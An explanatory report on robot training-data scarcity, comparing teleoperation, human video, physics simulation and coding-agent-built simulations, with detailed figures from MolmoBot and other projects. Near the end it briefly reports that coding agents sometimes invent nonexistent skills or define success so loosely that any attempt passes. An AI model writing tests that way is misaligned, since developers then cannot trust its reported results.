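# Simulation and generated video as answers to the shortage of robot training data

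## The shortage of robot data and how it is measured

In robot learning, a neural network learns from examples how to control a machine, a job that engineers otherwise do by writing rules and equations for each task. Good examples are scarce. Large language models learned from text that people had already written, but no comparable stock exists of recordings that pair a robot's sensor readings with its motor commands. Companies and laboratories are trying to build one. Some steer robots by hand for thousands of hours, some pay people to do housework with cameras on their heads, and some hope to generate the recordings with physics simulators or neural networks that produce video.

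A lot of money depends on whether simulation and generated video can relieve the shortage of robot data. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Investors have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots this year*, reports that the founders of Dexory, a maker of warehouse robots, complain that physical AI trails chatbots because it lacks data.

### What a training example contains

A robot's *policy* is the trained model that turns its camera images, joint readings and instructions into motor commands. *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (Allshire, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical policy, which controls a pair of inexpensive robot arms. At each decision it receives three small images, one from a camera above the table and one from each gripper, and 14 numbers for the state of the joints. It returns target joint positions for the next 30 steps, which cover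 one second of motion. A training example pairs what the robot sensed at some moment with the commands that followed.

A *demonstration*, or trajectory, records one attempt at a task from start to finish, pairing observations with actions. ABC-130K, released by Allshire and colleagues, contains 134,806 demonstrations averaging about a minute and a half each. They were collected through *teleoperation*, in which a person steers the robot remotely while a computer logs the cameras and motors. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, explains that the data fit the robot's real abilities exactly because the robot itself made every movement, but that each hour of recording occupies a robot and an operator, who often cannot feel what the gripper touches. The recordings are also specific to one *embodiment*, a particular robot body with its own joints, grippers and cameras.

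In *imitation learning*, the policy predicts the next action from the recorded observations, and training adjusts the network to bring its predictions closer to what the operator did. In *reinforcement learning*, a robot, usually a simulated one, learns by trial and error over many attempts, and a score strengthens whatever led to success. Reinforcement learning often relies on imitation learning, because a robot that never succeeds by accident has no success to strengthen. The newsletter Understanding AI describes a 2017 experiment in which researchers tried to teach a simulated hand to hammer a nail. Scoring only success didn't work. With extra points for intermediate steps, training took 50 hours. Using 25 human demonstrations reduced that to about six hours and produced better technique.

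Text can be used to train a language model without an operator, because the next word, which the model learns to predict, is already on the page. A robot model has to learn motor commands, which video of someone folding a towel does not record. *PointWAM* (2026) illustrates a common workaround. For one comparison, the researchers pretrained a model on first-person video with tracked hands, using 44 numbers per frame to describe the wrists and fingertips of both hands. Because human demonstrations "carry no commanded actions", they used the hands' next position as the action.

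Human video records where a hand went but not how hard it pushed. The difference matters most at the moment of touch. A robot arm under position control presses on a table because its target lies slightly below the surface. The table stops the arm short of the target, and the motors push harder the larger the remaining distance. A record of positions alone would show only an arm resting on a table. Human video also lacks joint torques, touch and the motor limits of any particular gripper (O'Shei, 2026, *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*). Some robot datasets include part of this missing information. RH20T, which Hao-Shu Fang began in 2021, contains more than 110,000 robot sequences with force, touch and sound, for tasks such as plugging in USB cables and cutting vegetables (Davison, *The data gap that's holding back robotics*).

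### The 100,000-year estimate

The best-known measure of the shortage comes from Ken Goldberg's editorial *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (*Science Robotics*, 27 August 2025). Goldberg is a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, and a co-founder of the parcel-sorting company Ambi Robotics. He estimated that one person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model, which takes in pictures as well as words. The largest teleoperation dataset he knew of came to about one year.

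Goldberg does not print the calculation. He refers to "commonly-accepted metrics" for converting word and image tokens into time, and cites a post on X from November 2024 by Kevin Black of the robotics company Physical Intelligence. The text part is easy to rebuild. A token is a word or a piece of a word, the unit in which a language model takes in text, and English runs to about 1.33 tokens a word. Suppose a training set of 15 trillion tokens and a reader who manages 250 words a minute without ever pausing:

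- 15 trillion tokens ÷ 1.33 tokens a word ≈ 11.3 trillion words
- 11.3 trillion words ÷ 250 words a minute ≈ 45 billion minutes
- 45 billion minutes ≈ 752 million hours ≈ 86,000 years

At ten seconds each, a billion images take only about 300 years, so text makes up nearly all of the total unless there are tens of billions of images.

The figure is accurate to within an order of magnitude at best. Someone who read for only eight hours a day would need three times as long. The choice of language model makes a far bigger difference. Potter gives about 300 billion tokens for GPT-3, whose release in 2020 convinced many researchers that scale was what mattered. By the same arithmetic, that would take about 1,700 years to read. He gives "tens of trillions" for the biggest models of 2026, and cites an estimate from the research group Epoch AI of about 300 trillion for all the good, accessible text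 in existence, which would take 1.7 million years. A robotics company's target would therefore be about a fiftieth the size if it set out to match GPT-3 instead of a 15-trillion-token model.

Goldberg says that at the rate of collection he saw, a general-purpose robot would arrive in 100,000 years. He doesn't expect to wait that long, and proposes putting robots that use conventional engineering into paid work now and collecting data from them as they work. His comparison also shows why the missing commands matter. By his count, YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, much of it showing people cooking, stacking and folding. If video without robot commands were enough, it would already have closed a third of the gap.

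### The datasets on the same scale

Dividing the hours of robot recordings by 8,766, the number of hours in a year, converts them to years. The table counts every hour equally, regardless of who or what did the work.

| Dataset | Hours | Years | Who or what did the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open X-Embodiment | about 2,000 | 0.2 | Robots of 22 types |
| AgiBot-World | 3,000 | 0.3 | Two-armed robots |
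| ABC-130K | 3,553 | 0.4 | Two-armed robots under teleoperation |
| Training data for π0 | over 10,000 | over 1.1 | Robots |
| Scale AI's collection | over 100,000 | over 11 | Robots, some under teleoperation and some autonomous |
| Egocentric-100K | 100,405 | 11.5 | Factory workers with head cameras |
| Ambi Robotics' production data | about 193,000 | 22 | Parcel-sorting robots |
| Training data for GEN-0 | 270,000 | 31 | People wearing recording devices |
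| Training data for GEN-1 | over 500,000 | over 57 | People wearing recording devices |
| NVIDIA's internal human corpus | 1 million | 114 | People, with head and hand tracking |
| Maxinsights' stock | 1.5 million | 171 | People, filmed from their own viewpoint |
| 15 trillion tokens of text | 752 million | 86,000 | A reader |

Open datasets recorded on robots are the smallest. Understanding AI in 2026 called ABC-130K the largest openly available dataset of robots performing tasks, and it amounts to five months of data. That is still a large advance on the few tens of hours in the largest research datasets around 2023, a figure Karl Pertsch, one of the organisers of Open X-Embodiment, gave Davison. His project reached about 2,000 hours by pooling recordings from 21 institutions. Private datasets are bigger. Physical Intelligence trained its π0 policy on more than 10,000 hours of robot data,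 according to *冲刺全球首个100万小时具身数据！三家国产公司，联手了* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. That total fits Goldberg's "order of 1 year".

Scale AI, which became known for supplying data for language models, told Davison that it had collected over 100,000 hours in a year, using teleoperators and robots that gather data on their own. Understanding AI reports that the company is also experimenting with cameras and gloves worn by people, so some of its data may belong in the human column. The Ambi figure is Goldberg's own and covers four years of production. Ambi's machines are the largest source of robot recordings in the table, but also the narrowest, because they all handle parcels.

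From there upwards, the data in the table were collected from people. The first very large figure came in November 2025, when the company Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported 270,000 hours (about 31 years) of "real-world manipulation trajectories", growing by more than 10,000 hours a week. The announcement described collection through thousands of "devices and robots", so a reader could easily have taken all of it for robot data. Five months later, Generalist said that the base models of both GEN-0 and its successor GEN-1 had been trained without any robot data, using recordings from low-cost devices that people wore while working. A news report, *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*, describes these "data hands" as wearable pincers that capture small movements along with images. Someone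 wearing pincers moves somewhat as a gripper does, so these hours are probably closer to robot data than bare-handed video is. Generalist then added roughly one hour of robot data for each task it demonstrated.

Larger sets followed in the second half of 2026. In November, NVIDIA released 100,000 hours of human recordings from an internal corpus that O'Shei puts at one million hours. In a promotional article, 凤凰网's *全球最大，谷歌Figure排队买！这个团队，撑起硅谷最火机器人* (2026), the supplier Maxinsights claims to have 1.5 million hours in stock and to have delivered two million to customers. The humanoid maker Figure pays members of the public to film their chores, and its *Introducing Index* gives a rate of 30 minutes of video every second. That is 43,200 hours a day, or a million hours in a little over three weeks. The rate counts uploads before Figure filters out poor footage, fraud and near-duplicates, and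 the company has not said how much remains.

Goldberg's ratio of 100,000 to one shrinks to a little under 900 to one when measured against a million hours of data. It has grown, if anything, when measured against open robot data, because ABC-130K is smaller than the one-year dataset he had in mind. Both comparisons are correct, and which to use depends on whether an hour of a person's work should count as an hour of robot data. There is no settled way to count the data. In August 2026, 量子位 cited an industry estimate of about 500,000 hours for all the high-quality interaction data in the world, but Generalist alone had claimed in April to have more than that.

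### Objections to counting in years

Time is an odd unit for information because an hour of one kind of data can take up far more storage than an hour of another. An hour of reading at 250 words a minute covers 15,000 words, or about 90 kilobytes of plain text. An hour of compressed video in Build AI's *Egocentric-100k* (2025) takes up roughly 250 megabytes, nearly 3,000 times as much. Recordings also vary. *Xperience-10M* combines six video streams with sound, depth, body tracking and motion sensors, and its 10,000 hours fill about a petabyte, some 400 times the storage per hour of Egocentric-100K. Text exceeds robot data by a factor of about 2,800 when measured in years, but robot data is larger when measured in bytes. The 15 trillion tokens of text occupy about 70 terabytes, while Generalist reports dozens of petabytes for GEN-0, several hundred times as much.

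Byte counts overstate how much useful information video contains. Egocentric-100K runs at 30 frames a second, and most frames repeat the one before, including background such as the factory wall. Robot commands are repetitive too. A two-armed robot like the one in ABC-130K needs about 1.5 million joint targets an hour, and each target barely differs from the last while an arm moves smoothly across a table. A count of useful information would have to exclude this repetition, and there is no agreed way to do that.

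Repetition across recordings is more expensive than repetition within one. 张 (2026) writes in the *Beijing News* article *机器人开始向更多人类买数据* that picking up a cup 10,000 times in one room is worth less to a general-purpose model than picking one up once in each of 10,000 kitchens, shops and warehouses. The head of a Chinese data supplier told the newspaper that the market already has too much laundry-folding data and that customers now want plumbing, car repair and hairdressing. Figure advertises variety as well as volume, with 373 tasks, 1,146 objects and 116 environments for every 1,000 hours, and discards clips that too closely resemble ones it has accepted. Generalist found in its own comparisons that the quality and diversity of data mattered more than volume. Potter says that, as he understands the trade, only a fraction of teleoperated data ends up being useful for training. A dataset's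 length in years therefore reflects how much recording someone paid for more than how much a policy can learn from it.

Hours of human recordings can clearly replace some hours of robot data. According to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), Figure's Helix 2.5 model succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts (56%) in 30 homes that the robot had never entered, compared with 9% for the same hardware and task data without pretraining on Index video. *EgoScale* (2026) pretrained a policy on 20,854 hours of first-person video with hand movements labelled as actions. The survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) reports that task completion in that project rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of human video to 0.71 with 20,000. It also lists what made the transfer possible: about 50 hours of human recordings with sensors arranged as on the robot, about four hours of robot data, and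 a robot hand close in structure to a human one. It does not establish how much of the gain would remain with a hand less like a human one. Pertsch doubts that human recordings can suffice on their own and expects fine control to require a large amount of robot data.

The main weakness of the 100,000-year figure is that it is based on the amount of data used to train language models, and no one has shown that a robot needs as much. People learn to speak and to fold towels with a tiny fraction of that experience. Many robot policies are also *vision-language-action models*, which are built on networks that have already learned from images and text, so they don't need robot data to learn what a towel is. The newest systems need very little data for each new task. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's GR00T 2 averaged 71% success across 50 tasks after one demonstration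 of each, and 95% after five. Generalist says that its GEN-1.5 model can learn a new task from as little as 12 seconds of demonstration.

Those results show how much data one more task takes after pretraining, and GR00T 2's pretraining used 100,000 hours of human recordings, among other data. They don't show how much pretraining data a robot would need to do most of what people do with their hands, reliably enough for a factory or a household. The requirement could be well below the language-model figure, given how much policies inherit. It could also be higher, since a policy has to cope with friction, weight and wear that no text describes, on robots with different bodies. Meanwhile, the supplier in the *Beijing News* says that 10,000 hours was a common scale in early 2025 and that customers have since asked for ten million.

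Developers already mix several sources of data. *HubEgo-100K* (2026) describes the "data pyramid" behind NVIDIA's earlier GR00T N1 model, with web data and human video at the base, synthetic data in the middle and robot recordings at the top. Developers disagree about which source can grow enough to fill the gap, and there are three main proposals. The first is to generate the missing data in a *physics simulator*, a program that calculates motion and contact from hand-written equations and renders what a camera would see. Thousands of virtual robots can practise in simulation at once. The second is to use *video world models*, neural networks that generate video of what happens next from an image and an instruction or a series of actions. NVIDIA claims that these models let a small team of demonstrators produce as much training data as would otherwise take thousands of people. The third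 is to keep recording the real world, on robots and on people, and to make each hour cheap enough that the total needed is affordable.

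## The case for physics simulation at scale

A physics simulator can run as many robots as the available computers can handle, and simulated robots don't wear out. The usual objection is that a policy may learn to control the simulated robot but not the real one, because simulated friction, light and motors never quite match real ones. The performance a policy loses when it moves from simulation to a real robot is called the *sim-to-real gap*. Engineers have often tried to narrow it by measuring the real robot and correcting the simulator. Ranjay Krishna, who co-supervised a simulation project at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, told Understanding AI that his group instead bet on overcoming the gap "with large amounts of diversity in simulation". The idea is that a policy that has coped with thousands of different simulated kitchens, cameras and surfaces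 should be able to handle a real kitchen as another variation.

Deepak Pathak, the chief executive of the robotics company Skild, extends this reasoning from robots' surroundings to their bodies. He argues that a model that has learned to adapt to enough simulated environments and bodies will also adapt to real ones. He also describes a chicken-and-egg problem that simulation could solve. Robots could gather data while doing paid work, but they need data before they are good enough for anyone to pay for the work. Most of the experts Understanding AI interviewed were less optimistic about simulation than Krishna and Pathak.

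### Domain randomization

The standard way to supply variety is *domain randomization*. The developer varies the simulator's physics, lighting, textures and cameras during training, so that the real world falls somewhere within the range. In reinforcement learning, the aim is to find the policy with the highest average score over all these versions of the world:

$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)} \left[ \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim (\pi,\, \xi)} \left[ \sum_{t=0}^{H} r(s_t, a_t) \right] \right]$$

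- ξ is one complete setting of the simulator: the friction of each surface, the mass of each object, the damping of each joint, the lights, the camera positions.
- p(ξ) is the distribution from which the developer draws the settings, for example a friction coefficient anywhere between 0.3 and 0.9.
- π is a policy, and π* is the best one.
- τ is a trajectory, the sequence of states s and actions a that results when π controls the robot in a world with setting ξ. It runs from step 0 to step H.
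- r is the reward for one step, and the sum is the score for the whole attempt.
- 𝔼 stands for an average. The inner one covers chance events within one world, and the outer one covers all the worlds.

The training program estimates these averages rather than calculating them exactly. For each batch of attempts, it draws new settings, adds up the rewards and adjusts the policy towards behaviour that scored well.

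A 300-gram mug weighs about 2.9 newtons, and a two-fingered gripper can hold it if twice the friction coefficient times the force of each finger is at least that weight. A policy trained only with a coefficient of 0.6 can learn to press with 2.5 newtons, and will then drop a real mug whose slippery glaze has a coefficient of 0.3. Training with coefficients from 0.3 to 0.9 can instead teach the policy to press with 5 newtons, which holds the mug across the whole range without anyone having to measure the real glaze. But that grip is twice as tight as the average mug needs, and it would crush a paper cup. A policy with a short memory could do better by starting gently and pressing harder if the mug slips, which is closer to the adaptation Pathak describes.

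The formula has two weaknesses. First, it scores a policy on its average performance, so the policy may fail in rare settings if handling them would lower its score elsewhere. Second, developers can vary only what the simulator models. If simulated cups cannot buckle, varying their friction will not produce one that does.

### Where the skill comes from

A simulator calculates what happens after a robot receives a command, but it doesn't find good commands. For that, developers use reinforcement learning, scripted planners, or a small number of human demonstrations from which a program generates many more.

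Reinforcement learning doesn't require human demonstrations, but the robot must occasionally succeed in order to learn. Suppose that hammering a nail has five stages (reaching, gripping, lifting, aiming and striking) and that random movement completes each stage one time in a hundred. The robot would then complete all five in a row once in ten billion attempts. The researchers in the 2017 hammering experiment therefore used *reward shaping*, giving points for touching the hammer, picking it up and bringing it to the nail. Even so, training took about eight times as long as it did with human demonstrations. Understanding AI adds that shaped rewards take a lot of labour to design and transfer poorly between tasks. Reinforcement learning also finds whatever scores well, including tricks that only work in the simulator. The policy trained with shaped rewards held the hammer in a way that probably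 would not have worked in reality, partly because the simulator did not model friction perfectly.

A robot learns faster by trial and error if it starts with some competence. Vedder's *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* proposes a two-stage approach modelled on language model training, with large-scale imitation learning followed by reinforcement learning in conventional simulators.

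A *scripted planner* is an ordinary program that works out the movements for one kind of task. Such programs are hard to write for real robots because they first have to find the objects with a camera. In a simulator, the program can read the exact position and shape of every object from memory. The simulator records the program's commands alongside rendered camera images, and the policy learns to produce the same commands from the images. Domain randomization works here too, but training rewards the policy for matching the script's actions across many worlds instead of for completing the task. The method is limited to tasks that someone can script, such as picking up a mug. It is much less obvious how to write a program that folds a crumpled shirt.

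MimicGen, a system Mandlekar and colleagues presented in 2023, starts from human demonstrations in a simulator. It cuts each demonstration into segments tied to one object each, such as reaching for a mug and then placing it on a machine. When the mug appears somewhere else, the program shifts and rotates the recorded movement so that the gripper follows the same path relative to the mug. It joins the segments, runs the result in the simulator and keeps it only if the task succeeds. MimicGen produced over 50,000 demonstrations of 18 tasks. The new demonstrations add positions and objects, but they still follow the original operator's way of doing the task.

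### Walking

Walking is the clearest success for simulation. In March 2025 Figure described how it had trained a digital copy of its Figure 02 humanoid to walk. The copy made millions of attempts, each scored by a program, which gave the company years of simulated experience in a few hours. *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* (Lee, 2026) reports that the trained policy then worked on the physical robot "with no tweaks or changes". Roboticists call this *zero-shot transfer* because the policy had no training on real data from that robot or task. Skild trained a model in simulation for the equivalent of 1,000 years, and it could control a four-legged robot even after engineers had sawn the legs in half. Understanding AI reports that practically every company making a humanoid now teaches it to walk in simulation.

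Training in simulation has used randomization for years. Freethink's *These robot legs taught themselves to walk* describes an earlier Berkeley project that randomly changed the simulation while a pair of robot legs learned to walk, sometimes reducing the ground's friction and sometimes adding a load. The real legs could then cross slippery terrain.

*Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (Ai, Dai and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for Pathak's argument about bodies. The researchers generated 1,012 simulated robots with two, four or six legs, varying the size of the limbs, the number of knees and the range of each joint. Their objective has the same form as the formula above, with the average taken over bodies. They first used reinforcement learning to train a separate expert for each body, which took about five days on 160 graphics processors (GPUs). They then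 trained a single policy to imitate all the experts. The more bodies the policy was trained on, the better it controlled bodies it had not been trained on, and adding bodies helped more than adding data from a few bodies. The benefit levelled off at around 100 bodies for robots with four or six legs, but continued for humanoids. The final policy walked on two real robots without further training, the four-legged Unitree Go2 and the humanoid Unitree H1. When the researchers restricted one of the Go2's knees by 20%, the robot settled into a stable limp.

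Several features of walking make it easy to transfer. The developer knows the robot's body in advance, including the mass of each part and the limits of each motor, and the body doesn't change from day to day. Contact is mostly between feet and firm ground, so a few numbers for friction, slope and stiffness describe it fairly well. The goal is easy to score, because the reward can increase gradually as the robot stays upright longer or moves closer to the requested speed, which gives reinforcement learning a useful signal from the first attempt. A walking robot also corrects itself constantly. If a foot lands a centimetre off, the next step can make up for it, so small errors in the simulator do not accumulate. Ai and colleagues' policy also used the state of the body and joints instead of camera images, so the simulator did not have to look realistic.

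Manipulation has few of these advantages. The robot is familiar but has to handle unfamiliar objects, a program cannot easily distinguish a half-folded towel from a badly folded one, and some failures, such as breaking an egg, cannot be undone.

### MolmoBot

The Ai2 project that Krishna co-supervised tests whether variety can make up for this. *MolmoB0T*, published in March 2026, describes policies that learned to handle objects from 1.7 million scripted demonstrations and no recordings of real robots. The demonstrations total 5,704 hours across about 94,200 simulated environments, with more than 11,000 different objects to pick up.

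For each demonstration, a program chooses a ready-made indoor scene, adds objects and randomizes the lights, surface textures, friction, inertia and cameras. The script takes a stored list of possible grasps for the object, discards any that the arm cannot reach or that would cause a collision with the gripper, and uses the best one left. It then plans the movement in phases: approach, grasp, lift, carry, lower and release. The program also adds small random errors to the commands so that the training data includes situations slightly off the ideal path. If the script drops the object, it starts again, up to three times. The Ai2 team gave these retries three times the normal weight in training so that the policy would learn to recover from mistakes. Only successful attempts went into the dataset. The scripts succeeded about 80% of the time at picking up an object with a fixed arm, but only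 about 25% of the time at opening drawers and cabinets with a mobile robot.

Generating MolmoBot's data took about 6,500 GPU-hours, so each GPU produced about 53 minutes of usable robot experience an hour. That is surprisingly slow for a method whose main attraction is speed. Ai and colleagues ran over two trillion simulation steps for their walking experts. If each step covered a fiftieth of a second, a typical interval for a walking controller, that was nearly 1,300 years of practice, or almost 600 hours for every GPU-hour. MolmoBot's program is slower because it has to render camera images, set up a new scene for each attempt and throw away failures. The Ai2 team estimates that resets and mistakes leave a teleoperator with about 20 minutes of usable data an hour, so one GPU still produces as much as about 2.6 operators.

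It is also cheap, at two to five dollars per hour of robot data. At that price, Goldberg's 100,000 years would cost between 1.8 and 4.4 billion dollars, well under half of what investors put into humanoid robots in 2026. But all those hours would show robots picking things up, putting them down and opening doors and drawers.

The Ai2 team tested the policies on a real Franka FR3, a widely used research arm, in four rooms at two institutions. Each room had ten tasks, such as putting a banana in a bowl or a marker in a mug, and each policy tried every task three times, for 120 trials per policy. The main competitor was π0.5-DROID, which Physical Intelligence trained on more than 10,000 hours of real data and then fine-tuned on DROID, an open dataset recorded with the same kind of arm and cameras. The Ai2 team also trained a model with the older π0 architecture on MolmoBot's data, to separate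 the effect of the data from that of the model.

| Policy | Robot data | Workroom | Kitchen | Bedroom | Office | All 120 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoBot | Simulated | 90% | 70% | 87% | 70% | 79.2% |
| MolmoBot, current images only | Simulated | 77% | 87% | 67% | 60% | 72.5% |
| π0's architecture | Simulated | 60% | 53% | 23% | 50% | 46.7% |
| π0.5-DROID | Real | 27% | 63% | 10% | 57% | 39.2% |
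| π0-DROID | Real | 3% | 20% | 0% | 13% | 9.2% |

MolmoBot succeeded twice as often as π0.5-DROID. The simulation-trained model with π0's architecture succeeded 56 times, which the paper's main text reports as 46.5%, and π0.5-DROID succeeded 47 times. Chance could account for that difference. The comparison with π0-DROID is more informative because the two models have the same architecture, and π0-DROID succeeded only 11 times.

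These results refute the claim that a policy always needs real robot data before it can handle real objects. MolmoBot still relied on other real data, because its main network is built on Molmo2, a pretrained vision-language model. During training, the team froze the part that processes images so that it would not adapt to the look of the simulator. The policy learned how to move from simulation, but much of its ability to recognise objects such as bananas came from Molmo2's pretraining.

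Opening doors went much worse. A policy trained only for that task opened 77.7% of doors in simulation. On a real two-armed mobile robot, it grasped the handle in four of nine trials and opened the door in two. Hardware faults occurred in five trials, including both successes, so the experiment is a poor measure of the true success rate. But the robot also failed in all four trials without a fault, because it hit something with its base, reached the limits of its joints or failed to grasp the handle. The team points out that two of the three doors had their handles on the right, which was rare in the training data. That explanation fits Krishna's view, since the policy struggled where its training data lacked variety. It also shows that a developer can easily leave something out without noticing, even with tens of thousands of environments.

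### Was the comparison fair?

The camera positions put π0.5-DROID at a disadvantage. In the DROID dataset, the external camera usually looks over the robot's left or right shoulder, while MolmoBot trained with cameras placed almost anywhere around the table. Only the kitchen had a DROID-style shoulder view. There, π0.5-DROID succeeded in 19 of 30 trials (63.3%) and MolmoBot in 21 (70.0%). The version of MolmoBot that uses only the current images succeeded in 26, and the version with π0's architecture in 16. In the other three rooms, MolmoBot succeeded in 82% of trials and π0.5-DROID in 31%. Most of the overall difference therefore comes from rooms with camera views unfamiliar to π0.5-DROID, although the rooms also differed in their objects and furniture.

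A user who wants to place the camera wherever is convenient would still count this as an advantage for MolmoBot. Moving a simulated camera takes no effort, whereas recording a thousand real demonstrations from a thousand angles takes a lot of work. The kitchen result better shows how well each policy handles objects when both have a clear camera view, and 30 trials are too few to distinguish 19 successes from 21.

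The choice of tasks also favoured MolmoBot, because every trial involved picking something up and placing it. MolmoBot has about 4,840 hours of data for this arm, compared with 350 hours in DROID. Nearly four-fifths of those 4,840 hours show the same kind of task, and the rest show objects being picked up without being placed. Physical Intelligence trained its models for a wider range of robots and jobs, which the trials did not measure. The results seem to show that a large amount of simulated data for the right arm and task beat a small amount of real data for that arm plus a lot of real data from other robots and tasks. This is still a good argument for simulation, because the 4,840 hours would cost only about 10,000 to 24,000 dollars at the team's prices, and no comparable real collection for this arm existed.

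Tests in simulation alone would not have settled how the two policies compare, because a policy trained on real images, like π0.5-DROID, has to transfer to simulated ones. On the Ai2 team's simulated tasks, π0.5-DROID averaged 10%, or 36% after some training on MolmoBot's data, while MolmoBot averaged 64%.

### Which kinds of variety helped

The Ai2 team also trained policies on smaller datasets to find out which properties of the data mattered. These policies only had to pick objects up, and the team tested each one in 30 real trials as well as in simulation. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 10,000 to 25,000 and then 50,000 improved performance, particularly on the real robot. With the total fixed at 50,000, increasing the number of object classes from 10 to 100 helped in simulation but soon stopped helping on the real robot. Adding environments had little effect in either setting.

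This result counts against the simplest form of the view that variety closes the gap. The team suggests that a few classes of object already contain enough different shapes to teach grasping, and that the pretrained vision model doesn't need more variety in how rooms look. Each environment also has several rooms, so even the smallest set was fairly varied. With only 30 trials per policy, the experiments could easily have missed a real improvement of ten percentage points. They also varied only objects and rooms, while domain randomization also covers friction, mass and cameras. The evidence on cameras is favourable, since MolmoBot did about as well from unusual viewpoints as from the standard one.

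The team compared policies that output a target position for each joint with policies that output the change from the joint's current position. The two did about equally well in simulation, but the policies that output target positions did much better on the real robot. A developer who tested only in simulation would have had no reason to prefer them.

Other large simulated datasets differ from MolmoBot's in size and range of tasks. GraspVLA (Deng and colleagues, 2025) learned from about a billion frames of synthetic data, against 295 million for MolmoBot, but it specializes in grasping. InternData-A1 (Tian and colleagues, 2025) contains 7,433 hours of simulated demonstrations of 70 tasks on four kinds of robot, in 227 environments. MolmoBot's dataset has about 400 times as many environments but covers only eight tasks, on two robots. *MolmoB0T* notes that developers who used InternData-A1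 still gave their policies further training for each task. GraspVLA and MolmoBot avoided that extra training by keeping to a narrow set of skills, while InternData-A1 covered more skills but did not avoid it. No one has yet shown a policy that learned a wide range of household tasks in simulation and then performed them in real homes with no real robot data. MolmoBot's developers do not expect simulation to replace real recordings entirely. They want it to supply the interactions that are easy to simulate, so that people can concentrate on tasks that are hard to script or simulate, such as work with cloth and tight-fitting parts.

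### Simulations built by coding agents

A program can generate thousands of rooms, but people have usually had to add tasks one at a time, choosing the objects, defining success and writing a planner or a reward for each. Lorica (2026) points out in *I changed my mind about world models* that it takes a lot of labour to build a simulation that captures the properties on which success depends. If this work took less labour, simulated datasets could include a wider variety of tasks, which is where they are weakest.

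Language models can write much of the necessary code. MIT CSAIL's *Using LLMs to code new tasks for robots* describes an early system, GenSim, which generated the kind of simulated tasks that experts had previously coded one by one. Newer systems build the surroundings. *AI agents create virtual playgrounds to help robots get crucial training data* (Shipps, 2026) describes SceneSmith, whose agents furnish simulated kitchens and hotels. *Chinese researchers tackle AI training bottleneck for household robots* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the Chinese start-up Ace Robotics and its partners can generate a whole home from a one-sentence prompt, with an average of more than 15 movable objects per scene. Ai2's experiments suggest that adding rooms alone may not help much with simple picking. Extra rooms should matter more for tasks that depend on the layout, such as clearing a table into a dishwasher.

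Kaiyuan Chen, Shuangyu Xie and colleagues at Berkeley use coding agents to set up simulations and write reward functions for complex tasks without any demonstrations (IEEE Spectrum, discussed in O'Shei, 2026, *Agentic simulation shifts the robotics data bottleneck*). If an arm keeps failing to drop a syringe into a disposal box, for example, an agent can produce dozens of differently shaped boxes and rewrite the reward function.

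*GaP* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system. One agent divides a job like making popcorn into parts, and others write code for each part using a library of 51 ready-made skills for seeing, grasping and moving. The agents then run the whole program in a simulator, look for the step that failed and revise it. They repeat this until a weighted sum of the success rate and the throughput (successes divided by the time each attempt takes) stops improving. According to a summary on the Hugging Face page for *GaP*, the resulting programs succeed 93–99% of the time when object positions vary, while learned policies fall to about 20%.

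This use of simulation differs from Krishna's. The system assumes the developer knows the workspace, the object shapes and the range of positions in advance, and it uses no domain randomization. It produces a program for one job in one place, so it reduces the need for training data instead of adding to the supply. Goldberg helped develop the system, and its approach resembles the conventional engineering he recommends for getting robots into paid work.

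A Berkeley experiment shows how much labour the agents can save. *减少对海量训练数据和人工编程的依赖，AI智能体让机器人快速掌握新技能* (张, 2026) reports that the researchers gave OpenAI's Astra model access to a simulator and a video of a real robot wiping ink off a metal rod with a sponge. In less than an hour, the model built and tuned a simulation of the task, including how the sponge deforms. It then wrote and improved a control program that worked on the real robot. In one test, the robot knocked the rod over because the program relied on a wrong estimate of the rod's weight. The researchers gave the model a video of the failure, and it corrected both the simulation and the program. Domain randomization would have covered the uncertainty with a range of weights, but the agent used the failure to make the simulation more accurate, which used to take an engineer's time. Goldberg's company Ambi Robotics has used the method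 to update about 30% of its American fleet, and in its tests each robot sorted over 15,000 more parcels a year, or about 40 a day.

Agents could also supply demonstrations for learned policies. In *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (2026), a general-purpose agent solved between 85% and 96% of the tasks in three simulated benchmarks without demonstrations or extra training. Like MolmoBot's scripts, it had access to the exact state of the simulation. The paper proposes recording the agent's successes as training data, so that people would not have to write a planner for every task. This would help only where planning is the hard part, because such an agent has no special skill in delicate movement.

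Transfer from simulation to a real robot can be easier when a model writes code instead of sending commands to the motors. The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks* describes a small coding model that practised stacking cubes in simulation, where its success rate rose from 4% to 44%. On a real arm it reached 76% with no further training. The model never had to interpret camera images itself, so the difference between rendered and real pictures hardly mattered.

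As simulations become easier to produce, checking the results becomes a new problem. O'Shei argues that the bottleneck moves from collecting data to evaluating and transferring policies, because a policy trained in simulation adapts to the simulator's assumptions rather than to the friction, slack and sensor noise of a real machine. Chen and colleagues report a more basic problem, which is that coding agents sometimes invent skills that do not exist or define success so loosely that any attempt passes. To make this less likely, their system has different agents write and test each program. A developer who generated a thousand tasks overnight would still need to find the ones with worthless tests, and a real robot can try only a few of the tasks.

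The same agents also reduce the human labour needed for practice on real robots. In NVIDIA's *ENPIRE* project, coding agents develop and improve policies on physical robots, with a 99% success rate at tasks such as putting pins in a box and cutting a zip tie. If agents can run experiments on real robots with little supervision, simulation is still faster and safer, but it saves less labour.

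## The case for video generated by world models

Folding a towel is hard to simulate or script. A video world model may avoid both difficulties because it has learned from an enormous amount of internet footage. It can depict folding cloth, pouring water and unfamiliar kitchens without anyone writing equations for them. If robots could learn from such videos, the supply of training data would depend mainly on how much computing power a company could buy.

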